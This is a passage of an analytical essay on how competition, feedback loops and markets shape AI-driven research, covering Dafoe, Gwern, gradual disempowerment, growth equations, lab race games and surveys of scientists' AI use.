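The political scientist Allan Dafoe made a better argument that the dates of AI breakthroughs can shift only a little, in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. Important ideas about training neural networks existed well before they had much effect, because computing was too expensive. Once it became cheap, any doctoral student could experiment, so someone would probably have found the missing ideas before long. The window for a breakthrough therefore runs from when computing becomes affordable to when so many people can experiment that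 a discovery is almost certain. This argument works well for ideas that a student can test on a small budget. It works less well for frontier models, because only a few companies can afford to train them and one company's refusal matters more.

### Competition as a filter

Dafoe's main contribution is a theory, published in 2015, of why technology sometimes seems to follow its own course. By the time of the interview, he was directing frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. He had noticed that scholars' conclusions depended on the scale they studied. Scholars who looked at a single workshop or committee found people arguing and choosing, and concluded that people shape technology. Those who studied centuries found steady trends that nobody seemed to have chosen, such as faster transport and rising energy use.

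Dafoe thinks technological determinists and their critics can both be right, each at their own scale. He imagines scientists who explain waves by wind and thrown stones, and who dismiss a colleague for saying that the moon raises the sea. The colleague has found a real pattern but can't yet explain how it works. Technological determinists were in the same position, and Dafoe offers economic and military competition as the explanation they lacked.

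When a new technology appears, most groups are free to ignore it at first. Then one group adopts it, becomes richer or stronger, and takes customers, capital or territory from the others, which must adopt the technology too or shrink. After enough rounds, all the surviving groups use it, even if most of them would have preferred a world without it. Dafoe accepts that technology merely opens a door, as historians who oppose determinism often say, but adds that competition "forces us through".

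Dafoe's main example is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for some 250 years, the government gathered gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns. Japan fell far behind Europe in weapons, though Dafoe goes too far in saying it lost the technology, since farmers kept using guns against wild animals. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships and cannon, demanded trade, and promised to return the next year with more ships. Fifteen years of upheaval followed, and a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

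Japan's rulers had made a real choice that lasted two centuries, until foreigners who had chosen differently became strong enough to reach them. Dafoe takes a less dramatic example, Britain's electricity supply, from the historian Thomas Hughes. Small local power stations suited British ideas of local democracy but cost more to run than a connected system, and in 1926 Parliament set up a board to build a national grid.

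Both cases indicate that the mechanism applies only when the technology gives a real advantage, rivals are close enough to use it, and the people who abstain depend on something those rivals can take away. Even then the pressure takes time, so people may be able to abstain for a working lifetime, even if they couldn't for a century. Where one of these conditions is missing, people have room to choose, as Japan did when the sea separated it from its rivals. Competition also constrains the general direction more than the details. It may lead every navy to adopt steamships without determining how each ship is designed.

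Milner and Solstad make a similar argument about states in *Technological Change and the International System*. They argue that leaders who face more international competition are more willing to adopt policies that speed up the spread of new technology, because these leaders fear attack or coercion by countries that already have it. If Milner and Solstad are right, the pressure to spread technology varies with world politics and is not a constant property of technology.

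Competition can have this effect without destroying anyone. Engineers test wings in a wind tunnel to avoid crashing aeroplanes, and managers likewise imagine what a rival would do to them and act before it happens. Dafoe calls this vicarious selection. It explains why a lab might drop a safety review even though no lab has ever gone bankrupt over one. It also makes the theory harder to test, because managers are responding to their beliefs about rivals, which may be false.

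Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, considers such beliefs important in their own right. He cites the sociologists' example of a solvent bank that fails because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Labs that expect a race may create one in the same way. If so, better information or a credible promise from a rival could slow them down without any change in the technology. That would be a form of steering that Barnett and colleagues overlook.

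Dafoe joined DeepMind partly because he thinks a great deal depends on the ideas and character of a few people at decisive moments. But he doubts that people can easily redirect technology, because they would have to see two workable paths before the market did and then predict the consequences of each. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers who were worried about safety developed it, and it proved essential to commercial chatbots. Dafoe suggests that without them it might have come two years later, when companies found they needed it.

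Two years is a short time in the history of technology, but it may affect whether people have a safeguard before the system it is meant to protect them from exists.

### Agents in place of tools

Dafoe's mechanism concerns the adoption of AI in general. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern applies a similar argument to the kind of AI that people adopt. He calls an AI a tool if it works out an answer and shows it to a person, who decides what to do, and an agent if it acts on the answer itself. A map program that suggests a route is a tool, and a car that drives the route itself is an agent. These terms describe software, and either kind can fit the tool model or the process model.

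Gwern's economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If one step takes a fraction h of the total time and cannot be sped up, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/h times as fast. A person who accounts for half the delay in a share-trading system therefore limits it to twice its present speed.

The same arithmetic applies to research. Suppose a project takes ten days, nine for an AI to search for a proof and one for a mathematician to read it. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, its search takes about two hours. The reading still takes a day, which is now 92% of the project's total time. Skipping it would have saved only a tenth of the time when the AI was slow, but now a rival that skips it finishes about twelve times as fast.

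People may also become the weakest part of the system. Gwern describes the history of advanced chess, in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The remaining human contribution was largely to prepare openings.

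Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, as well as faster. An AI that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a question, and which experiment to run next. A medical trial that adjusts as results come in can answer a question with fewer patients than one whose plan is fixed. He reasons that an agent with enough experience to learn when acting is unhelpful should do at least as well as a tool, because it can always limit itself to giving advice. The argument fits research well because so much of research consists of deciding what to try next.

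Gwern concedes that law, fear of disasters and the danger of many systems failing at once may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though he thinks the pressure to adopt them will remain. There are also many options between an AI that only gives advice and one that acts without limits. Trading programs already act faster than anyone can supervise, but their owners restrict what they may buy and how much they may risk. A research agent could likewise be allowed to run any calculation but not to publish or spend money. Current models also gain some of their skill from predicting large bodies of fixed text, which requires no action in the world, so agents' advantage in intelligence may be smaller than Gwern expects.

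Chess is also an unusually favourable example for Gwern's argument, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. In mathematics, Lean can check whether a proof is correct, so a lab can stop having people read its proofs without accepting more incorrect ones. The lab does lose the understanding those readers would have gained, and whether that hurts it depends on whether anyone pays for understanding. Gwern's argument is most convincing for research whose results a machine can check, and weaker where people disagree about what counts as success.

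### When institutions stop needing researchers

Competing institutions can still treat people well as long as they need people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask in *Gradual Disempowerment* what happens when that need disappears. They call an economy, culture or state "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want. People keep these systems aligned partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Because the systems need human work, people also help keep them aligned without trying. For example, a government that depends on taxes has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated, and workers can spend their wages on what they want.

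If AI does people's work more cheaply, workers and citizens have less influence. A strike no longer stops production, and a state that taxes AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies can spend their growing wealth on lobbying for rules that make them richer still, so economic problems spread to politics. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end with people unable to influence their own future, even if no AI rebels and no one plans it.

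They concentrate on the economy, culture and states, but note that similar arguments could apply to research. Applying them is straightforward. Scientists do not own the laboratories they work in, but they have leverage because their employers need them. They can refuse a project, leave for a competitor, or insist on a standard of evidence. A company that can run a thousand copies of a model loses little when one scientist resigns. A university that gets its discoveries from rented models has less reason to keep the mathematicians who complain about them.

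The training of researchers may decline before AI can do their work, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. A department that expects AI to prove most theorems within five years has less reason to take on a doctoral student now. In ten years it will have fewer people who can judge what the AI produces, and will depend on the AI more than if it had kept training students.

Evidence for the mechanism is indirect, since no society has yet run without human labour. Drago offers oil-dependent countries as a partial comparison. Many of their governments have invested little in their people because they don't depend on them for revenue. He acknowledges exceptions, and Mechanize cites Qatar as one, so the loss of economic leverage does not alone determine how a state treats its people. Oil states also still need workers, soldiers and officials, so the comparison may understate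 the effect of losing that leverage entirely.

In October 2025, the researchers who advance AI had this kind of leverage. Drago reports that Meta offered one of them a billion dollars, and he argues that money alone could not yet buy progress. As long as that holds, a few hundred people could slow a lab by leaving it. This leverage weakens as AI takes over more of the labs' research. It also never protected anyone else. Scientists had plenty of leverage when they built nuclear weapons, but the public had very little say.

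Jedlička objects mainly that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that runs only one way. In their account, lost wages lead to lost votes, which lead to more lost wages, and nobody fights back. He considers this determinism with some sociology added. In past technological upheavals, people interpreted events, formed movements, and provoked countermovements, and he expects AI to cause serious conflict well before people lose their influence. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, possibly before such AI exists.

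Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not manage to notice the process and coordinate to stop it, because the institutions they would use, such as the state and the press, would be under the same pressure. The quick support for the medallists' declaration suggests that noticing and organising are the easier part. But signing a declaration takes little effort, and collective action works best while the people taking it are still hard to replace. Both sides could therefore be partly right, with resistance that is strong early on but gradually loses bargaining power.

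### Science was already a competition

Most of these arguments start from a time when people were in charge and competition had not yet taken over, but such a time is hard to find in research. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) describes mathematics as a contest that had strict, unwritten rules long before AI. Bessis, who left mathematics to found a machine-learning company, recalls that a definition earned no credit, explaining other people's work counted against you, and the best jobs went to whoever had proved the hardest theorems.

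His own career illustrates the effect. He thinks his most original work is a pair of definitions in a preprint he never submitted to a journal. Other mathematicians later built on the ideas, which also appeared in a 700-page book. But his standing rose because of a different paper, in which he used one of the definitions to settle a well-known conjecture. Describing himself as two people, he says the one who solved the conjecture was a "social parasite" of the better mathematician who wrote the definitions.

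Competition for credit could also stop work from being done, even when profit played no part. Bessis once announced a theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk, hoping that a younger mathematician would write out the proof. The proof stayed unwritten, and he now thinks that by claiming the result he removed anyone else's incentive to write it.

In *A critique of the mathematical economy*, Gutiérrez (2026), a doctoral student at Bristol, tries to explain how mathematical work acquires value, using terms from the labour theory of value. He concedes that there is no clear reason why mathematics has to be understood as an economy. In his account, the true value of a theorem or definition is the time an average mathematician would need to produce it, and its use value comes from later work that relies on it. Authors turn true value into something tangible through referee reports, publication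 and prizes, and eventually letters of recommendation and jobs.

In this scheme, a conjecture can gain use value the longer it stays open, and whoever proves it receives part of the accumulated value. This helps explain why labs went after old and famous problems. Mathematicians had treated those problems as valuable for decades, so a company that wanted to impress the public could rely on their judgment without understanding the subject. The scheme also suggests why AI is so disruptive. If a theorem's value depends on how long an average mathematician would need to prove it, that value becomes unclear once a model can prove it in an hour.

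Bessis based a forecast on these incentives. In April 2026 he described a "nuclear scenario" in which, a year later, an AI lab would spend a few billion dollars on computing to attack the Riemann hypothesis and publish a proof two million lines long in Lean. Alpöge's proof came after seven months and was much longer. Bessis (2026) recounts in *Beyond the theorem economy* that on 17 November, while preparing a talk, he thought 2027 or 2028 was the earliest likely date. The forecast's success is only modest evidence that prestige predicts the research agenda, because the Riemann hypothesis was the obvious target for anyone who wanted attention, whatever their reasons.

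If mathematicians were already competing for prestige, both models need a more realistic starting point. Supporters of the tool model cannot assume that mathematicians chose their questions freely until AI companies arrived, nor can supporters of the process model treat every sign of rivalry as a new loss of control. The important question is whether one person can do less to change the course of research now than before.

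Competition for prestige left some mathematicians with considerable freedom to choose what they worked on. A tenured mathematician who ignored the famous problems lost status but kept a salary, and could spend ten years on definitions nobody had asked for. An AI lab that ignores those problems may lose the investors who pay for its computers. Mathematicians also award the prestige themselves, so they could change how they award it, as Cowen proposes, but they don't control the terms on which investors fund the labs.

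## Economic models of feedback loops and races

Economists have written several parts of the process model as equations. This requires them to state how strongly each cause acts, which makes it easier to find the assumption that produces the result.

### The feedback loop as an equation

Most recent models of AI research start from a growth equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

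Ȧ = δ · R^λ · A^(1 − β)

Here A is the quality of AI software, meaning the amount of research one computer can do with it, and Ȧ is the speed at which it improves. R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, between 0 and 1, accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the speed of improvement, and if λ is lower, the speed less than doubles. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas get to find as the easy ones run out.

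Agrawal and colleagues' formula for science is the special case in which λ is 1 and β is 0, so a fixed number of scientists produces the same percentage growth forever. Historical evidence suggests a higher β, because steady growth in industries from farming to semiconductors has required ever more research effort (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

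Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g:

g = δ · R^λ / A^β

If only people do research and their number stays the same, g falls as A rises.

Now let AI do the research. With K computers, each doing an amount A, research effort is R = K · A. Suppose also that the lab spends its earnings on renting computers, and that a 1% rise in A raises those earnings, and therefore K, by m%. K is then proportional to A^m, and the growth rate becomes

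g = constant · A^(λ(1 + m) − β)

Growth speeds up when the exponent is positive, that is, when

λ(1 + m) > β

The left side is the boost to research from better software and more computers, and the right side is the added difficulty of the next improvement.

In an invented example, λ is 1, β is 2, and the first doubling of A takes twelve months. Every doubling of A doubles research effort through better software but also makes further progress four times harder. If the number of computers is fixed, each doubling therefore takes twice as long as the one before. If earnings double whenever A doubles (m = 1), the extra computers make up the difference and each doubling still takes twelve months. If earnings quadruple (m = 2), each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

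| Months for each doubling of A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of computers | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 | 372 |
| Earnings double each time | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| Earnings quadruple each time | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 23.25 |
| Earnings quadruple, but each round includes two months of work AI cannot do | 14 | 8 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.75 | 33.25 |

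After five doublings, the software is 32 times as good in every row. Reaching that level takes 31 years with a fixed number of computers and less than two years if earnings quadruple each time. In the faster case, all later doublings, however many, would fit into the next three weeks. Economists call this a singularity. No real quantity can become infinite, so at least one of the assumptions would have to fail before then.

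Suppose the owners of the accelerating lab spend only half their earnings on computers. Each doubling then takes twice as long, and the singularity moves from month 24 to month 48. By the replacement test, their choice makes a difference of two years, but growth still speeds up. To keep the pace constant, they would have to halve the share they reinvest at every doubling, while their rivals reinvested everything.

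This result depends on earnings turning into computers at a fixed rate. In practice, someone has to decide to invest the money, and Cunningham and colleagues note that labs' budgets depend largely on investors' expectations rather than current revenue. If investors lose confidence, m can fall while the software keeps improving. The equation has no term for investors' judgement, so it can't be used to show that this judgement doesn't matter.

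### Disputed values

Cunningham and colleagues leave money out of their estimate of the feedback loop because they expect larger economic loops to work more slowly. They multiply three numbers. The first is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort, which they put at about 1 because both have roughly tripled every year. The second, about 6.5, is how strongly better algorithms raise AI capability. The third is how much a more capable AI adds to research effort, for which they have almost no direct evidence.

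They therefore calculate how large the third number would have to be for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration. One extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, would have to add at least 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Engineers at Anthropic reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive, after a rise of 16 points in a little over a year. That works out at 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is too high. They also think the return is rising. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

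*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress that other models combine in a single variable A. Efficiency is how much research a computer does on tasks AI can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks AI can perform at all. If only efficiency improves, research is limited by the tasks that only people can do, and if only capability improves, the same computers are spread over more tasks. Each therefore needs a return above 1, and a high return on one cannot make up for a low return on the other.

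Tadepalli's best estimate of the return is 3.45 for capability, well above the threshold, and 1.07 for efficiency, barely above it. The efficiency return corresponds to λ/β in the equation above, which the invented example set at 0.5. Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% ranges of 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. An explosion occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations overall, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

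Results differ even more among models of the whole economy. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, include both technological and financial feedback loops. In their simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, base their forecast on seventy years of American automation and find that economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Even if the entire economy came to resemble the computer industry, their model would not produce an explosion until around 2060. The main difference is how quickly machines take over the tasks that people still do. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough, while Jones and Tonetti infer the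 speed of automation from the past.

All these calculations may leave out a further limit, on how much adding researchers can speed up research. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) objects that standard models let research go arbitrarily fast, given enough researchers. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements in order. Better tools for dividing up work raise this limit. If those tools improve quickly, the explosion happens as before. If they improve more slowly, it comes later, or growth settles at a higher but steady rate. Trammell notes that researchers have barely studied how fast such tools improve, so even exact values for λ and β would not settle whether or when an explosion would happen.

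### A stage that AI cannot do

The last row of the table adds two months to every doubling for work that AI cannot do, such as physical tests. The first doubling takes fourteen months and no later one can take less than two, so progress can become at most seven times as fast, and there is no singularity. This is Amdahl's law, which Gwern applied to people who supervise AI.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones also lets a research team move money to the tasks that slow it down. Suppose a team spends a third of its budget on machines and the rest on people, and the machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do. The team can spend the freed third on people, which raises their output by half. The machine tasks also stop causing delay, which raises overall progress by another half. Research becomes 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times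 as fast, however intelligent the machines are.

For larger gains, machines have to take over tasks from people. Under the same assumptions, infinitely capable AI that took over a quarter of people's tasks would make progress at most 4 times as fast. If it took over 90%, progress would be at most 225 times as fast. These figures depend heavily on how much one weak stage holds back the rest. Benjamin Jones helped estimate this for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and the median was close to the value used here. However, that study compared different groups of people, not people and machines. Jones expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking, and perhaps only modest ones in drug development or particle physics.

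A bottleneck can also change who sets the research agenda. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) of Google DeepMind argue in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that as ideas become very easy to produce, the money and equipment for testing them become the scarce resource. The inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years. If an AI proposes a thousand treatments and hospitals can test three, whoever picks the three decides what researchers find out. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, writes that computers can invert matrices very quickly but people must still decide which hypothesis to test. Bottleneck models show how much this task would slow research if people kept doing it, but they don't establish that people will.

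Some bottlenecks are political. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Residents who objected had some influence over the pace of AI research, but the growth equation does not include that influence.

### A race between two labs

The growth equation treats AI research as a single activity, so it leaves out rivalry. In an invented game, two labs compete for a prize worth 10, such as the credit for a famous result and the contracts that follow. Each lab can be fast or careful. If both choose the same speed, they split the prize equally, but if only one is fast, it takes the whole prize. Each fast lab also causes expected damage of 3 to both labs through accidents, errors and lost public trust. Each cell below lists Lab A's result first.

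| | Lab B is careful | Lab B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A is careful | 5, 5 | −3, 7 |
| Lab A is fast | 7, −3 | −1, −1 |

Whatever B does, A gets 2 more by going fast, and the same is true for B. Both therefore go fast and each loses 1, although each would have got 5 if both had gone slow. This is the game's only equilibrium, meaning that neither lab would gain by changing its choice alone.

If a director at Lab A insists on care anyway, Lab B wins the prize and Lab A is worse off, but the expected damage to each lab falls from 6 to 3. By the replacement test, the director makes the race less dangerous but doesn't stop the rival from going fast.

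A government could fine any lab that goes fast. Since going fast is worth 2, a fine of 1 changes neither lab's behaviour, but a fine of 3 makes care the better choice for both labs, whatever the other does. Anyone who can impose a large enough penalty can therefore steer the outcome, even though neither lab's director can.

Mutual verification can work without a government. Each lab promises to be careful as long as inspectors confirm that the other is careful too, and to go fast otherwise. A lab that cheats gets 7 if its rival doesn't find out in time, but −1 if the rival does and speeds up as well. If q is the chance of timely discovery, cheating brings 7 − 8q on average. When q is above one quarter, this is less than the 5 each lab gets when both are careful, so even imperfect inspection can be enough to deter cheating. Verification doesn't guarantee a careful outcome, however, because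 two labs that both expect a race will still race.

More rivals make agreement harder. With five labs, an equal share of the prize is worth only 2, so a lab that breaks the agreement gains 5, and the fine has to be larger than 5. If two other labs respond by joining the race, the chance of timely discovery has to be about two in five. Only three labs would race, because a fourth would gain just 2.5 as its share of the prize and suffer 3 in extra damage. The three fast labs would still cause damage of 9 to each of the two careful ones.

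The game depends on the winner taking nearly everything. If the slower of two labs keeps more than 2 of the 10, both do better by being careful, even without fines or inspectors. In mathematics, a later proof can still earn credit if it is stronger or easier to understand. We cannot learn from the game how much second place is actually worth, and labs act on their own beliefs about that.

The best-known model of an AI race is *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which is how much a team minds a rival's success. At an enmity of 0, a team values a rival's safe AI as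 much as its own, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader can choose a safety level as high as its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, without being overtaken. If it chose a higher level, the second team would prefer to cut its own safety and overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. Better relations between the teams therefore reduce the danger even when the technology and the number of rivals stay the same.

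Extra teams can increase the danger in this model too, partly because they tend to shrink the leader's advantage. Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. The case for verification in the simpler game still holds, because inspectors there check only whether a lab is careful. Inspectors who also revealed how close the rivals were could make the race more dangerous.

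### Profit and the direction of research

Models of races and feedback loops mostly concern the pace of research. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a theory about its direction in *Directed Technical Change* (2002). In his theory, firms choose which technologies to improve based on expected profit. This attracts research to scarce goods, which fetch high prices, and to goods with large markets. Market size matters more when buyers can easily replace one good with another.

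In a simplified version, the expected profit from a month of research is

V = c · p · M

where c is the chance of success, p is the profit per user and M is the number of users. Suppose that a coding tool and a treatment for a tropical disease each have a 1% chance of success and a million possible users. The tool would earn $10 per user and the treatment $2. A month's work is worth $100,000 on the tool and $20,000 on the treatment, so firms work on the tool. A research director who prefers medicine gives up $80,000 a month, and rival firms carry on with the tool. But if a public fund adds $10 to the profit on each treatment, the treatment becomes worth $120,000 a month and firms switch to it without anyone ordering them to.

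Evidence from medicine supports the assumption about profit. In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Acemoglu and Joshua Linn studied how drug development responded to changes in the age structure of the American population, which drug companies cannot influence. They found that a larger potential market for a type of drug led to many more new drugs of that type.

The subsidy may only need to be temporary. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hémous modelled research on clean and dirty technologies. Researchers build on earlier work in their own field, so if the dirty technology is ahead, a market without intervention keeps improving it. If clean technology is a good enough substitute, temporary taxes and research subsidies can help it catch up, after which profit keeps researchers working on it. Waiting makes the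 change more expensive. In the invented example, suppose that each subsidised year adds one percentage point to the treatment's chance of success. After five years, a month's work on it is worth $120,000 without a subsidy, so the fund can close.

AI can have the opposite effect if it raises the chance of success more for some projects than for others. Cunningham and colleagues think rapid acceleration is most likely where machines can easily check results, as in software and mathematics. If AI raises the coding tool's chance of success to 10% and leaves the treatment's at 1%, a month's work on the tool is worth $1 million, and the public fund's extra $10 is far too little. Cunningham and colleagues list directed technical change among the features their model still lacks, so their estimates cover how fast AI improves, not which questions it goes on to answer.

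Acemoglu's theory partly supports both models. Firms follow profit whoever runs them, as the process model predicts. But identifiable people set taxes and subsidies that can redirect a whole industry, perhaps permanently, which is close to the tool model. Tomašev and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a future in which AI agents and scientists trade laboratory time and other scarce resources. They want people to design these markets deliberately so that research with public benefits gets enough funding. The designers would then have more influence over the research agenda than most of the traders.

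The hopeful half of this argument assumes a government that stands outside the market and wants what is best for society. If companies can lobby for the subsidies they prefer, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, public money may go to whatever is most profitable for them. The theory identifies a policy that would work, but it cannot show that a real legislature would adopt it. The theory also fits some researchers badly, including tenured mathematicians who ignore both profit and prestige.

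### Novel and incremental questions

AI can also change what scientists study when they care about being useful rather than about profit. *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models scientists whose reward depends on how much their discoveries help decision-makers such as doctors. In the model, questions lie along a line, and neighbouring questions tend to have similar answers. For example, a doctor who knows what a drug does at 10 mg and 50 mg can guess what it does at 30 mg. A scientist can either fill such a gap or test a dose beyond the highest known one.

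Without AI, a discovery at a moderate distance d beyond the last known point is worth

d − d²/(6q)

where q is the amount of uncertainty at which the doctor stops acting on a guess. A more distant discovery helps with more questions, but it leaves more uncertainty about the points in between. Suppose q is 10 and research costs almost nothing. The value is then highest at a distance of 30, where it equals 15, so a scientist who knows the effect of 50 mg tests 80 mg next.

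Suppose the doctor has an AI that perfectly answers every question between two known points if they are close enough together. Gans calls the largest gap it can handle its operational range. Within that range the uncertainty disappears, so a discovery at distance d is worth the full d. With a range of 12, the scientist can gain at most 12 with the AI's help, less than the 15 from testing 80 mg without it, so the next test is still at 80 mg. With a range of 20, a test at 70 mg is worth 20, so the scientist takes a shorter step than without AI. With a range of 40, the scientist tests 90 mg, which is a longer step than without AI.

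As AI improves, it can therefore make research less adventurous at first and more adventurous later. Gans calls it "working to the AI" when scientists shorten their steps in response. They do this only if research is fairly cheap. When research is expensive enough, scientists take short steps even without AI, and AI never shortens them further.

Gans considers the shorter step efficient, because doctors get perfect answers across the whole gap. But a planner who also counts the benefit to later researchers would keep taking longer steps for a while after individual scientists had shortened theirs. During that time, public funders have a reason to pay for bolder questions. The best target is a discovery between one and two operational ranges away, because the AI can then cover the whole gap after one more result near the middle.

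Nobody in this model tells scientists what to study, but once they adapt their work to the AI, the length of their steps equals its operational range, which depends on the lab that builds it. A lab that extends the range from 20 to 40 therefore changes the next question for everyone in the field, perhaps without intending to, while a scientist who refuses to adapt changes only one project.

The result assumes that AI can fill gaps in existing knowledge but not go beyond it. That was a common view of language models when Gans wrote the paper in 2025, but it is harder to defend now that Alpöge has used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified. If AI can make distant discoveries itself, its range no longer limits which questions are worth asking, and whoever assigns its tasks chooses between near and distant questions. The model also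 assumes that scientists know what AI can do and plan accordingly, so evidence that topics have actually narrowed has to come from publication records.

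## Surveys, project reports and publication records

In the autumn of 2026, two large studies looked at how scientists use AI in their ordinary work. OpenAI ran one, and Google ran the other with MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Both companies sell the tools they studied, but they also hold usage records that outsiders cannot see.

### A growing queue of untested ideas

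Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, combined about 15 million anonymised interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. To find the scientific work among the Gemini interactions, they removed private and educational use, kept interactions from the occupations that do most research, and then used a classifier to separate scientists from others in those occupations.

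Nearly half of the surveyed scientists used AI every day. On average they estimated that it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. That gap is much too large to be due to chance in a sample of 637 people. These answers are impressions, since nobody counted the hypotheses or timed the work.

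Codreanu and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks are moving to later stages of research, especially physical experiments and validation. In an invented example, a laboratory comes up with ten hypotheses a month and tests eight. With AI it comes up with twenty and tests nine, so the share tested falls from 80% to 45% and the backlog grows by eleven a month instead of two. Whoever allocates the equipment now rejects more than half of the laboratory's ideas.

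This fits the tool model, because the people who allocate equipment are easy to identify. But the surveyed scientists also reported a shift towards safer questions. A long queue could be one cause, if laboratory heads with too many candidates pick the ones most likely to work. The scientists also reported more insights from other fields, so not all the changes were towards caution.

### Who supplies the question

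OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* reports that 68% of scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas, based on usage records rather than a questionnaire. The study covered more than 580,000 messages from 1,819 academics with free access to ChatGPT. Scientists counted towards the 68% if they sent at least three messages about research ideas. Only 251 of the participants, about one in seven, also answered survey questions.

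All 1,819 scientists had applied for the free access, and OpenAI had planned to pick its first cohort by lottery. A lottery makes the winners representative of the applicants, but not of scientists who never applied. Software sorted the messages by topic and nobody read them. This protected the scientists' privacy, but 许 (2026) points out in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* that it also ruled out checking the classification by hand. The study's three authors all have ties to OpenAI.

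智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026) reports the most useful numbers on who steers, a breakdown of the messages about ideas. In about 35% of these messages, scientists asked ChatGPT for help with a specific question they supplied. In 36% they asked it to improve an existing idea, in 23% they asked it to propose research questions, and the other 6% fitted none of these categories. Scientists therefore brought the question or idea themselves about three times as often as they asked for one. OpenAI found that they commonly asked ChatGPT to propose questions while exploring directions, and did so less once they were working on a specific question.

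Counting messages gives them all equal weight. A scientist may send one message asking what to study next, which may determine two years of work, and then fifty about the details of the answer. Another may ask for twenty proposals and use none. Chris Liao, who co-wrote the study, told reporters that nobody yet knows how many AI-generated ideas end up in papers. Elisabeth Bik, a scientific integrity consultant, worries that scientists who get ideas from AI will crowd into the same popular topics.

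OpenAI also found that scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of requests on average, and more often when the task required greater expertise. OpenAI takes this as a sign that scientists stay involved after delegating. The other two thirds are harder to interpret, because a scientist who sends no second message may have checked the answer elsewhere, accepted it unread or thrown it away. Checking takes time, and about 45% of the survey's respondents listed it as a difficulty, more than named any other problem.

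The same respondents estimated that their work would take 1.9 times as long without AI. The ratio was 2.83 for writing research software and 1.35 for administration. Almost all (98%) expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. As EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) explains, respondents had to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI, so their answers were expectations. In mathematics and statistics, 31% thought AI would cut the ten years to three or less, compared with 10% in engineering, where ideas usually need physical tests. Respondents expected AI to affect the pace of research more than its agenda. Of the reasons they gave, 52% concerned finishing tasks faster and 23% concerned finding more promising questions.

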